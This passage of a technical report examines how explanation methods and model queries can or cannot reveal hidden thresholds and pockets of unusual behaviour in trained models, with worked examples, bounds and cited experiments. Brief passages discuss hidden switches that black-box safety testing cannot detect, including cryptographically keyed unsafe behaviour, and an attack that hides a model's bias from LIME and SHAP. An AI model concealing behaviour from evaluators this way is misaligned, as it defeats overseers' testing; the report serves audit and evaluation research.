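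Limits on slope and curvature are more useful here because they also apply in uncovered regions. If the slope can change by at most β per unit of distance, the output at a distance t from the explained input differs from the straight-line forecast by at most β·t²/2. For Example A, the smallest valid β is about 144, so the gradient at x1 = 5 rules out an extra rise of 0.6 only within a distance of 0.09. Ruling it out as far as x1 = 10 would require β below 0.048.

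A Lipschitz constant works similarly. With Example A's value of 7.52, the output at x1 = 5 rules out a rise of 0.6 only within a distance of 0.08. A constant of 0.1 would rule it out up to x1 = 10. But a rise of nearly 0.6 within 0.18, as in Example A, needs a slope above 3, so assuming a limit of 0.1 already excludes such a transition without any explanation. The training data can't confirm that assumption in regions they don't cover.

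### Are trained models this awkward?

These theorems concern the worst case over rich sets of models. Training favours some functions over others, though, and explanations may be reliable for the functions it favours. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule this out, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in most of their experiments with trained networks.

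The objection is strong where there are data. The altered version of Example A, which falls to −1.40 between 9 and 10, would predict very badly on any examples there. Training on such examples would discourage the drop, and testing on them would reveal it. Neither happens in an uncovered region. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires freedom to change the model somewhere away from the explained input, and uncovered regions leave that freedom.

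Knowing how the model was trained can still help. As the first section explained, ordinary training on Example A's data probably would not produce a jump at 8, so someone who trained the model has good reason to doubt that it has one. Explaining single predictions does not strengthen that reason. The reason is weaker if the network started from someone else's weights.

The argument from p and q does not depend on the worst case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a jump at x1 = 8. If the gradient at x1 = 5 is 0.02 with or without the jump, seeing that gradient leaves the chance at 5%. The same holds for any explanation that uses only outputs where x1 is at most 7.96. An explanation could still provide indirect evidence if models with hidden thresholds also tended to behave differently where there are data, but someone would have to show that they do.

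Günther and colleagues stress that their results also apply to developers debugging their own models, who have no reason to deceive themselves. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) reports that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

People who receive an explanation usually know less about the model than its developer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) discusses a loan applicant who receives a counterfactual from a bank. The applicant can't assume that the bank would avoid using an oddly behaved model. The paper illustrates the risk with a random forest, a common type of model, in which increasing a person's working hours beyond the counterfactual's value reverses the favourable decision.

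Another possible remedy is to collect more explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* studies auditors who pool many predictions and explanations and check them for consistency, and it proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries they need. For a hidden threshold, the location of the queries matters as much as their number. If all the explained inputs are ordinary cases between 0 and 6, p and q have identical gradients at every one, and no consistency check could distinguish the two models.

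### Explanations that cover a region

An explanation can rule out a threshold within a region if it comes with a guarantee for that region. Günther and colleagues define a *locally stable* gradient explanation as the gradient at x₀ together with a radius r and a bound δ on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance within r of x₀. They prove that this explanation is informative for functions with bounded slope, whereas the gradient alone is not.

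For Example A at x1 = 5, a guarantee with r = 2 and δ close to zero is correct. It rules out a jump between 3 and 7, a range that includes a stretch without training data. With r = 4, the region would extend past the threshold, and the smallest correct δ would be about 144, which would reveal the transition even though the gradient is still 0.02.

Günther and colleagues (2026) turn such guarantees into *explanation cards*, which state in plain language where an explanation holds. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual is that the applicant would get the loan with savings of 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, this remains valid for any savings above that amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in certain other features, such as the applicant's job, may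 also alter the decision.

The guarantee about savings has no upper limit, so it covers amounts that no applicant in the data had. For this applicant, it rules out a hidden threshold at any higher level of savings. A card for the point (5, 5) in Example B could guarantee an output of 0.2 for every x1 up to 8, whatever x2 is. Extending that guarantee past 8 would make it false, so the threshold is at 8. To give such a guarantee, the provider has to check the model's output throughout the region. In a small decision tree, this only requires looking at the leaves that overlap the region, but in a large forest or neural network it can take far more computation.

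## How have explanation methods done in experiments with a known answer?

The theorems in the previous section describe the worst case. To learn how explanation methods do on models that people train in practice, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model, which may have learned something else. The truth about the model is the one that matters when searching for hidden thresholds.

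Researchers can compute the known answer by changing part of an input and recording how the model's output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a group of features S as f(x) − f(x without S), an approach they take from a collection of artificial bird pictures with removable beaks and wings. They use artificial data partly because removing a feature from ordinary data can produce an input unlike any real one. Artificial data make the answers cleaner, but the experiment then does not test regions without training data.

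### Direction and sensitivity in trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested their theory on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three standard image collections. They trained ten networks on each, differing only in the random seed, and picked 20 test examples. For each example, they varied one feature at a time across 20 values, up to 10% of the feature's observed range in either direction.

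The outputs at these 20 values gave the true answers to two questions: whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down, and whether the model is sensitive to the feature. The model counted as sensitive if its output varied more than in 80% of comparable trials on 100 other examples.

They then tried to answer the same questions from attributions alone. They took a large positive attribution to mean "raise this feature", and a large attribution of either sign to mean "sensitive". Because the results depend on what counts as large, they tried 40 cutoffs and plotted the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. Guessing produces a diagonal line on such a plot.

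SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data are often so simple that the slope at one point describes the whole window. They published the curves without summary scores, so the differences are hard to quantify. SHAP's extra computation did not help. On tabular data it used 500 groups of features and 100 baseline points, or roughly 50,000 model evaluations per explanation, while a gradient takes one backward pass.

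Example A suggests one reason for SHAP's poor results. With training data spread evenly from 0 to 6, SHAP's attribution of x1 is 0.02·(x1 − 3). Raising x1 increases the output everywhere, but the attribution is negative for every point below 3, so its sign is wrong for half of the data. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline is the average training point. If the baseline is the smallest value, the attribution is 0.02·x1 and its sign is always right. A baseline of minimum values also generally did better than one of averages in the experiments.

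Bilodeau and colleagues point to published fairness research that uses attributions to decide which features to adjust, although a SHAP attribution compares an input with a baseline and was never meant to give a direction. Their experiments show that this common way of reading attributions is unreliable, even when the attributions are correct. They used a non-default version of LIME that samples 100 inputs close to the explained one and doesn't use bins.

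These tests were almost entirely in covered regions. In Example A, a 10% window extends 0.6 on each side of a point, so it never goes beyond 6.6. The gradient would give the right direction at every training point, whether or not there is a threshold at 8. In Example B, the window extends 1 on each side, and a training point with x2 above 8 has x1 at or below 7, so the window can reach the edge of the pocket but never enter it. Bilodeau and colleagues report similar results for windows of up to 50% of the range, which in Example A would extend past the threshold from points near 6. But they didn't look for thresholds there, and a method's success at describing the surroundings of real cases is weak evidence of how well it will do further out.

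### Naming the feature that switches the rule

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran a test that is closer to this report's subject because it includes a real threshold. They generated data with 11 features, X1 to X11, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. In one of their problems, the outcome depends on the product of X1 and X2 when X11 is negative, and on the squares of X3 to X6 otherwise. They call X11 a *switch feature* because it appears in neither formula and only decides which one applies. Since X11 matters for every example, a perfect explanation would always include it.

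They compared SHAP and LIME with four learned explainers: L2X, INVASE, REAL-x and their own method, Hide&Seek. Each of the four trains one network to select the important features of an example and another to predict the outcome from those features. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each method identified the switch, averaged over three problems, at increasing levels of correlation between every pair of features.

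| Correlation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 18 | 16 | 29 | 34 | 68 | 88 |
| SHAP | 81 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 90 | 97 |
| L2X | 58 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 56 |
| INVASE | 55 | 6 | 56 | 79 | 69 | 84 |
| REAL-x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Hide&Seek | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Each figure comes from a single run, which may be why INVASE drops to 6% at a correlation of 0.1. LIME, SHAP and L2X had to name exactly five of the 11 features, and a random choice of five would include the switch 45% of the time. SHAP's 81% is well above chance, and LIME's 18% is well below it.

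LIME's low score makes sense because it fits a sum of one-feature effects. In the problem described above, the average outcome calculated from the formulas is 0.50 when X11 is negative and 0.56 when it isn't. The switch changes which other features matter but hardly changes the average, so a linear surrogate is unlikely to give it a large coefficient. Ellinson and colleagues tried training on a million examples instead of 10,000, but this didn't help. LIME still found only about half of all the important features in the switch problems, and SHAP found about three-quarters.

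The rise in LIME's score with correlation is harder to interpret. Ellinson and colleagues score explanations against the rule that generated the data, but the methods explained models fitted to those data, a tree-based model for SHAP and a neural network for LIME. When all the features are strongly correlated, a model can use X11 as a stand-in for the others. LIME may then identify X11 for that reason, without having detected the switch.

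INVASE and L2X fail for a different reason. They replace unselected features with zero, which lets the selecting network pass information to the predicting network through its choice of features. The selecting network drops the switch, X11, whenever it is positive, and the predicting network learns that an exact zero means "positive". Training favours this because the predictions are just as good with one feature fewer. Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a pair can leave out the switch at least as often as the data fall on its more common side, which is half the time here. Over 20 runs with uncorrelated features, INVASE selected the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. REAL-x avoids the problem by training the predicting network first, and Hide&Seek avoids it by filling in random values from the data instead of zeros.

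All of these results overstate how well the methods would do in a region with no training data. The switch is at 0, the middle of X11's distribution, so half of the training data lie on each side of it. If only 1% of the data lay beyond the switch, then by the same proof INVASE could leave out X11 99% of the time. If no data lay beyond it, X11 would have no effect on any example, and a method that never named it would get a perfect score. Ellinson and colleagues also tested real features with artificial outcomes, using age as the switch in credit data and longitude in Californian housing data. The longitude boundaries also run through areas with plenty of data. None of these tests measures whether a method can locate the threshold, so even a perfect score would only mean that it names the right feature.

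### Cutting age into steps

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) created sharp transitions in an existing model. He trained a random forest to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. He then left the forest unchanged but rounded each person's age to the middle of a bin before passing it in. With three bins of equal width, the forest receives an age of 29.2 for everyone below 41.3, and an age 24 years higher for anyone slightly older. He used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal shares of the people, and each time explained the same 120 predictions with LIME and with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

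Both methods use random samples, so their attributions change a little from run to run even if the model doesn't. Patel measured this noise first. In the original model, the attribution of age typically moved by 0.0003 between two runs of KernelSHAP and by 0.0022 between two runs of LIME. He then compared the effect of the steps with the noise of the same method:

| | 3 equal-width bins | 5 equal-width bins | 10 equal-width bins |
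|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, change relative to noise | 59 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| LIME, change relative to noise | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

KernelSHAP's change was larger than its noise in all six versions, but LIME's was larger in only two, both with three bins. Without the noise measurement, LIME would have seemed to respond in every version. When the ratio of change to noise is below 1, a user comparing two ordinary runs of LIME could not tell the effect of the steps from chance. A ratio this low doesn't mean the steps had no effect, because Patel used the same random samples with and without them.

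Patel stresses that he measured change, not correctness, and he doesn't claim that KernelSHAP detects steps better than LIME. He shows that using KernelSHAP to explain the forest behind the rounding step is exactly the same as explaining the original forest with rounded ages, so part of the change comes from giving the forest a different input. Completeness also forces any shift in the output, relative to the average, to appear in some Shapley value, whereas the constant term in LIME's linear fit can absorb it. LIME may also respond more weakly because it fits a straight line across several steps, which averages them out. Patel suggests narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it is smaller than a bin, which should bring out the steps if this explanation is right.

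The fit of LIME's surrogate did not reveal the added steps. Its median R² was 0.545 for the original model and between 0.543 and 0.545 for all the stepped ones. In Example A, a single sample beyond the threshold was enough to make the fit poor, because the model is nearly linear elsewhere. The model here is a random forest, which itself consists of steps, so adding a few more makes no visible difference to an already poor fit.

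The steps are all inside the observed range of ages, with people on both sides of each, so this experiment too is easier than finding a hidden threshold. Patel could also compare the same forest with and without the steps, which an auditor can't do. In Example B, LIME's coefficient of −0.007 at (5, 5) comes from about 50 samples in the corner and varies by only roughly 0.001 between runs, so it is clearly distinguishable from noise. But someone with only one model can't see what the coefficient would have been without the pocket.

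### Planting a threshold outside the data

Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that plants a threshold outside the training data and checks which explanation methods find it, though one may well exist elsewhere. A 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues, which Patel cites, does use a model's behaviour away from the data, but its purpose is to hide the model's bias on ordinary cases from LIME and SHAP.

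Some benchmarks include thresholds but don't test whether explanation methods can find them where there is no training data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets whose true Shapley values can be calculated. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses three of these datasets, including one whose output has steps, to compare LIME, SHAP and random numbers. However, agreement with the true Shapley values is the wrong measure for hidden thresholds. The benchmark calculates these values from conditional averages, and in Example B the correct conditional values are zero, so a method could match them perfectly and still miss the pocket.

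A suitable test is not hard to design. Take a trained network f and add a pair of ReLU units like the one in the first section:

f(x) + (h/w)·[max(0, x1 − c) − max(0, x1 − c − w)].

The tester chooses the location c, the height h and the width w, and can limit the size of the region beyond the threshold by adding a second pair that brings the output back down. In Example B, replacing x1 with x1 + x2 and setting c to 17 puts the threshold at a combination of values with no training data. In a forest that sums its trees' outputs, one extra tree can create the same kind of threshold. The tester should check that the added term is zero on every training and test example, so that measuring accuracy on them can't reveal it.

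The test should vary each of these four quantities separately, since they affect methods differently. For example, width matters most to a method that relies on slopes, while a method that looks at outputs depends mainly on the size of the region behind the jump. The threshold's distance from the data also matters or, for an empty combination, the number of features that must be high at once. For some methods, the result is certain in advance. Default LIME gives the same explanations of training points whether or not Example A has a threshold at x1 = 8, so it can detect the threshold only as often as it raises a false alarm.

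A benchmark that ranks explanation methods should give each one the same number of queries. Patel acknowledges that his budgets don't match. His KernelSHAP used 60,000 model evaluations per explanation (1,500 groups of features with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000. The benchmark should also include random querying with the same budget, because an explanation method that finds fewer thresholds than random queries has no value for this purpose.

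False alarms are the hardest part. Attributions don't explicitly identify thresholds, so the tester has to set a rule in advance for when an explanation counts as an alarm and which region it points to. The rule then needs testing on models without a hidden threshold. One control is the same network without the added units. Another is a network that rises just as far in the same region but gradually, like the function in the previous section that had the same SHAP attribution as Example A. A third has a jump of the same height in a region where the data support it. The controls should also include forests, because their ordinary steps could trigger false alarms under a rule designed for smooth networks.

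To show with 95% confidence that a rule's false-alarm rate is below 5%, one needs to test it on at least 59 models with no hidden threshold and get no alarms. Even a 5% rate may be too high in practice. If one model in 20 has a hidden threshold and the rule catches 90% of those, slightly more than half of all alarms will be false.

Planted units may be unrealistic, though. They are perfectly aligned with a feature and inactive on all the data, which would make them easy to spot for anyone inspecting the network's internals. A more natural experiment would be to train the network on data from the whole range, with a real jump at 8, and give the tester only the examples below 6. The network would then learn the threshold through training, and the experimenter could locate it by querying the network at closely spaced inputs.

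Such a test can be useful despite the objection that anyone able to run it could find the threshold by querying the model directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well methods explain the behaviour of language models, answers the same objection to its own test. It argues that people most need these methods where they can't check the answer, so it is useful to build similar tasks where they can. For hidden thresholds, this means including models with 30 or more features, which nobody can search exhaustively but whose thresholds the experimenter knows.

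## How many model queries does it take to find a threshold?

Finding a hidden threshold by querying the model involves *detection*, which is getting a first query onto the far side of the threshold, and then *localisation*, which is working out where the boundary runs. The number of queries needed for detection depends mainly on the size of the region behind the threshold. Localisation often needs far fewer queries because it can build on the answers already received.

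### The chance that every query misses

Let ε be the share of the sampled space that lies behind the threshold. A random query misses this region with probability 1 − ε, and n independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^n.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), however steep the jump is. This is close to 3/ε when ε is small. In Example A, a fifth of the range from 0 to 10 lies beyond the threshold, so 14 random queries are enough. The corner square in Example B covers only 4% of the space, so it takes 74.

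The cost rises quickly for a pocket that depends on several features at once, because the shares multiply. The table shows how many random queries give a 95% chance of hitting a pocket that spans a tenth or a half of the range of each feature it depends on:

| Features the pocket depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each range | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | about 30,000 | about 3 million |
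| Half of each range | 5 | 11 | 23 | 47 | 191 |

The number of features in the model does not matter here. If a model with 30 features changes its behaviour wherever x1 exceeds 8, 14 queries still suffice, because a fifth of all random inputs lie beyond the threshold whatever values the other 29 features take. A threshold that cuts across the whole space therefore usually takes few queries to find, unlike a small pocket.

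There are exceptions. Suppose a 30-feature model changes its behaviour when the features add up to more than 200 out of a possible 300. Only about 0.07% of random inputs exceed this threshold, because high and low values mostly cancel out. Random sampling would need over 4,000 queries, although a single query with every feature at its maximum would cross the threshold.

The sampling range also matters. Outside the training range there is often no natural limit, so the searcher has to choose one. Sampling x1 uniformly from 0 to 100 would put 92% of the queries above 8, but if the unusual behaviour occurred only between 8 and 10, just 2% would fall in that region.

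If n random queries find nothing unusual, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the region's share of the sampled space is below about 3/n. For 1,000 queries that is 0.3%, but with six features, a region of that size could still span 38% of each feature's range.

Whether 3 million queries are practical depends on how fast the model runs. At 1,000 queries a second, they take 50 minutes. If each query is a simulation that runs for a minute, they take almost six years.

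A regular grid can do slightly better than random sampling. A grid with ten evenly spaced values for each of six features takes a million queries and is certain to hit any pocket that spans a tenth of each feature's range. But a grid tries few values of each feature. With 729 queries it tries only three, so it can miss a change that depends on x1 alone and occupies a tenth of x1's range. 729 random queries would almost certainly hit that change.

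### Turning a Lipschitz constant into a guarantee

Nobody knows ε in advance, but a Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on it. The output can change by h only over a distance of at least h/L, so a peak of height h has a minimum size.

Bilodeau and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for plain querying. The task is to distinguish models whose output never exceeds 0 in some region from models whose output reaches h somewhere in it. (Zero can stand for any expected output, if one subtracts that output from the model first.) The region extends over a distance r in each of d features. The test queries n random inputs in the region and raises an alarm if any output is above 0. It never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a peak is at least

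1 − [1 − (2h/(L·r))^d]^n.

This is one minus the probability of a miss, where ε is the share of the region taken up by a cube with sides of 2h/L around the peak.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model with ten features changes its output by more than 1% when the features change by up to 5%, given that L is 1. Each side of the cube is then 40% as long as a side of the region, so the cube fills about 1/9,500 of the region. They state that roughly 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90%, but the formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and requires about 22,000 for 90%.

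The proof also assumes that the whole cube fits inside the region. If the peak is in a corner, only half of each side fits, so the share of the region that the cube covers shrinks by a factor of 1,024 and the number of queries grows to about 22 million. This case is realistic because a model may well behave most unusually when many features are at their limits.

In Example A, the difference between the model and the line 0.2 + 0.02·x1 has a height of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 7.5. For these values, the formula requires 186 queries for a 95% chance of detection, although 14 are enough. The formula's number is higher because it is based on the narrowest possible peak, which is only 0.16 wide, while the output in Example A stays high up to 10.

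The guarantee also fails if L is too low. If L is set to 0.02, the steepest slope in the training range, a spike of height 0.6 would have to be 60 wide, so a single query anywhere would seem to rule it out. A valid L therefore has to come from analysing the model itself. Example B has no finite L, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but 74 random queries still work.

### Does it help to choose queries adaptively?

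An adaptive search uses the answers so far to choose the next query, but this may not help before the first hit. If a model is flat everywhere outside a pocket, every query that misses the pocket returns the same answer, so a list of queries drawn up in advance would work just as well until one hits.

Suppose the pocket fills one of N non-overlapping cells, each equally likely. Since n queries reach at most n cells, the chance of a hit is at most n/N. If the pocket spans a tenth of the range in each of six features, there are a million cells, and a 95% chance of a hit takes at least 950,000 queries. Random sampling takes about 3 million, so no strategy can reduce the number by much more than a factor of three here.

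Bilodeau and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a limit for every querying strategy, including those that also receive the model's gradient at each input:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1 + n/⌊L·r/(2h)⌋^d,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the ten-feature example, L·r/(2h) is 2.5, which rounds down to 2. The theorem then shows that a detection rate of 90% without false alarms takes at least 922 queries. Most of the gap between 922 and the 22,000 that random sampling needs comes from the rounding.

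Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, derives related limits for safety testing. They concern a model with a hidden switch that is on for a share ε of the test inputs but for a larger share δ of the inputs the model meets in use. One illustration is a self-driving car whose tests included little snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Let G be the amount by which the switch raises the expected loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1. Anyone who estimates the loss in use from n random tests then has an expected error of at least

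(δ·G/4)·(1 − ε)^n

for either the model with the switch or an otherwise identical one without it.

The last factor is again the probability that every test misses the region where the switch is on. With ε = 0.001, δ = 1 and G = 1, the bound is 0.23 after 100 tests and 0.01 after 3,000. If that region contains no test inputs, ε is zero and more tests do not lower the bound.

Srivastava proves that the worst-case error of any adaptive strategy is at least (ε·G/4)·(1 − nε). The proof scatters the switch across the input space by using a random function to assign each input a number between 0 and 1. The switch is on wherever this number is below ε. The numbers for any n inputs are independent, so earlier answers provide no information about the next input, and each new query has the same chance ε of finding the switch on, however it is chosen.

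This second bound is much weaker than the bound for random tests. For the same ε and G and 100 queries, it is 0.0002, about a thousand times smaller, because a scattered switch is as rare in use as in testing. A scattered switch also has no shape, so one hit doesn't make it easier to find the rest, as it does for the thresholds and pockets in Examples A and B. The simpler argument about cells is therefore better evidence that adaptive choice doesn't help find a compact pocket.

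Srivastava's preprint has some errors. It states that ln(1/η)/ε random queries are necessary to detect the switch with probability 1 − η, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. The difference is negligible in practice. For ε = 0.001 and a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives 2,996 queries and the true minimum is 2,995. The preprint also extends the result to switches that only partly change the output. This extension assumes a difference of at least c, but its proof uses a difference of at most c. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain such switches. Srivastava also argues that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a model can have unsafe behaviour that no feasible number of queries would reveal to someone without a secret key.

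Choosing queries adaptively can help before the first hit if the model's behaviour near the threshold reveals it, for instance through a slope leading up to it. Example A shows little sign of its threshold, since the output at x1 = 7.9 is only 0.004 above the straight line.

### Bisection

Once there is a query on each side of a threshold in one feature, it is easy to locate by bisection. Suppose Example A outputs 0.30 at x1 = 5 and 1.00 at x1 = 10. Bisection queries the midpoint, checks whether the output is above or below 0.65 (halfway between the two outputs), and keeps the half of the interval whose endpoints have outputs on opposite sides of 0.65. The output is low at 7.5, high at 8.75, high at 8.125, and so on. Each query halves the interval, so nine queries shorten it from 5 to about 0.01 and place the threshold between 7.998 and 8.008. Evenly spaced queries would need about 500 for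 the same precision.

However, bisection finds where the output crosses a value, even if the output doesn't jump there. The gradually rising function from an earlier section, 0.2 + 0.02·x1 + 0.15·max(0, x1 − 6), crosses 0.65 at x1 = 7.94, so bisection would return nearly the same point as in Example A. Querying both models at x1 = 7.8 and x1 = 8.2 shows the difference, because the output rises by 0.61 in Example A and by 0.07 in the gradual model.

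With several features, bisection works along any line whose ends are on different sides of the boundary. In Example B, ten queries on the line from (9, 9) to (0, 9) locate the edge at x1 = 8, and ten on the line from (9, 9) to (9, 0) locate the edge at x2 = 8. These 20 queries describe the whole pocket if it is known to be a rectangle that reaches the upper limits of both features. Otherwise, each line gives only one point on the boundary. The boundary of a pocket in six features is a five-dimensional surface, and covering it with ten points in each direction would take 100,000 lines.

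### Tracing a boundary with few queries

Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, exploit the fact that many boundaries have a simple shape. Their algorithm is for scientific simulations, where each query can be expensive, but it needs only inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a trained model. It has five steps:

1. Start from one or more points. From each, query the limits of the space in both directions along every feature. Estimate whether there is a jump between neighbouring points. If so, query between them and repeat the process there in all directions, until the jump lies within a set distance of the queried points.
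2. Label the queried points near each jump as belonging to the high side or the low side.
3. Fit a *support vector machine* to the labelled points. This is a classifier that returns a positive number on one side and a negative number on the other. The estimated boundary is the surface where it returns zero.
4. Pick a random point, move it to where the classifier is close to zero, and query the model there, unless an earlier query is very near. Compare the output with those of the nearest labelled points on both sides, and give the new point the label of the closer match.
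5. Refit the classifier and return to step 4.

Step 1 uses *polynomial annihilation*, which combines the outputs at neighbouring points in such a way that smooth trends cancel and only the jump remains. For three equally spaced points a, b and c, with a possible jump between b and c, the simplest version that removes a straight-line trend is

f(a) − 2·f(b) + f(c).

If the algorithm starts at x1 = 5 in Example A, it also queries 0 and 10. The formula gives 0.20 − 0.60 + 1.00 = 0.60, exactly the height of the jump. The plain difference between the outputs at 5 and 10 is 0.70, because it includes the gentle slope. Gorodetsky and Marzouk combine estimates of several orders to avoid detecting false jumps. Between 0 and 5, for example, the three-point estimate is −0.60 but the plain difference is +0.10. Their rule treats estimates with opposite signs as no jump.

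The search finds Example A's threshold immediately because it queries the limits of the range. In Example B, a search that starts only from the centre queries (5, 5), (0, 5), (10, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 10). All five outputs are 0.2, so it stops without finding the pocket. Gorodetsky and Marzouk note that several random starting points make the search more robust. In Example B, a random start has a 36% chance of having at least one feature above 8, and one of the queries at the limits then lands in the pocket. Seven starts, or 35 queries, give a 95% chance of detection, which is about half the number of queries that random sampling needs. This reduction depends on the pocket touching the limits of both features.

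Gorodetsky and Marzouk tested their algorithm on a model of a genetic switch in the bacterium *E. coli*, whose final state changes abruptly as four parameters vary. After an average of 127 queries, the algorithm's boundary put 99% of random test points on the correct side. An earlier method that follows the boundary in small steps needed 31,379 queries, and one that repeatedly divides the space into smaller boxes needed 91,250. Gorodetsky and Marzouk explain that the boundary in this test is almost flat, so the classifier needs only a few points to describe it. More complicated boundaries required more queries, but the error fell below 1% in all four of their two-feature tests.

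The number of features affected the first step, the search for edges, the most. In a test with 2 to 10 features, the number of queries needed to find every edge grew exponentially and made up most of the total once there were more than three features. Stopping after 10 or 20 edge points reduced the number of queries by several orders of magnitude at the higher feature counts, and the later steps still reached 99% accuracy. A few edge points were enough to calibrate the labels because the jump was about the same size everywhere in this test.

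Another test had 20 features and a pocket that depended on three of them. The algorithm needed about 475 queries to classify 93% of points near the boundary correctly, compared with around 10,000 for the older boundary-walking method. But the algorithm started at the centre of the pocket. The pocket fills about 0.1% of the space, so random sampling would need about 2,900 queries to have a 95% chance of finding it, about six times as many as the algorithm used to trace it.

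The algorithm also has no reliable test for whether it has found every part of a boundary. Gorodetsky and Marzouk considered stopping when the classifier predicted held-back labels well, but rejected this because the labelled points cluster around the parts already found, so an undiscovered pocket elsewhere would not affect the score. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness as a measure of the original model.

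### Dividing the space into cells

*Stratified sampling* divides the space into cells and draws a fixed number of queries from each, so no large area goes unsampled. In Example B, one query in each of 25 equal squares is certain to hit the pocket, because the pocket fills exactly one square. If the pocket instead covered a quarter of each of four squares, the chance of hitting it would be 68%, compared with 64% for 25 ordinary random queries. With equal cells, stratified sampling is never worse than ordinary random sampling with the same number of queries.

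An adaptive version sends further queries to the cells where the outputs vary most. This refines a boundary efficiently after a hit, but it can make detection worse. Suppose someone divides Example B into four quarters and draws ten queries from each. The pocket fills 16% of its quarter, so there is a 17% chance that all ten queries miss it and the quarter looks flat. If the outputs vary a little in another quarter, a rule based only on variation would then send every remaining query there. To avoid this, the searcher can reserve part of the budget for cells that look flat.

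The number of cells also grows as features are added. Della Santa and Pieraccini (2024), in *Graph-Instructed Neural Networks for Sparse Grid-Based Discontinuity Detectors*, reduce the number of points to query by using *sparse grids*, which combine grids that are fine in some features and coarse in others. Their two-feature example has 65 points, while the full grid would have 289. With four features and the same finest spacing, the same kind of rule gives 401 points instead of 83,521.

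One method trains a neural network to mark the grid points close to a jump, using the model's outputs at all the points. The network's connections follow a graph that links neighbouring grid points. This graph stays the same when the grid shrinks, so one trained network can work at any scale. A recursive procedure uses the network to narrow down the boundary. In tests with two and four features, the networks also found boundaries in functions unlike those they were trained on, and they did better than ordinary networks without the graph.

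A detector can detect a jump only if the grid has points on both sides of it. The 65-point grid, stretched over the range from 0 to 10, has three points in Example B's corner. But it has none in the equally large square where both features lie between 0.1 and 2.1, because its points are concentrated along certain lines. The network would therefore receive the same outputs whether or not there was a pocket in that square. If there was one, 65 random queries would have a 93% chance of hitting it at least once.

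### An optimiser that stops at the jump

Instead of sampling, one can use an optimiser to look for unusually high or low outputs. *Direct search* is a common type that needs no gradients. It queries the model one step to either side of its best point so far and moves if the output improves by enough. If neither query gives enough improvement, it halves the step. The search can close in on a discontinuity from one side without querying the model on the other.

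Consider the function

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.25·(1 − x)² for x < 1, and g(x) = 0.1 for x ≥ 1.

A search for the lowest output starts at x = 0 with a step of 0.25 and accepts a move if the output falls by more than the square of the step. It moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5. At 0.75 the output is lower, but not by enough, so the search halves the step. It then moves to 0.625 and 0.75, rejects 0.875, halves the step again, and continues towards 1.

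The search never reaches x = 1. It accepts a move only if the step is less than 40% of the remaining distance to 1, so after an accepted move the next step is less than two-thirds of the distance that remains and can't overshoot. The search settles on an output of 0.5, although the output at x = 1 is 0.1. The result looks like an ordinary minimum because the curve flattens out as x approaches 1.

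The outcome depends on the details of the method. If the search doubled its step after every successful move, its fourth query to the right would be at x = 1 and would return the low output. One precaution is to make a few extra queries around the final point, at distances that don't depend on the last step size. Here, a single query at 1.01 would reveal the jump.

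## How can one find a pocket of different behaviour and tell whether data support it?

A *counterfactual search* starts from an input x and looks for the nearest input x′ with a different prediction, minimising the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). Most people use the result as an explanation, but the search can also detect thresholds, because it finds where the prediction changes and not just the slope at x. It doesn't show whether training data support the model's behaviour beyond that change, so that needs separate checks.

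### Where the search stops

The search compares classes, so a model that returns a score needs a cutoff. Take x1 = 3 in Example A, where the output is 0.26, and suppose that outputs above the cutoff count as "high risk". The nearest counterfactual depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual (x1) | 5.00 | 7.98 | 8.04 | 9.50 |

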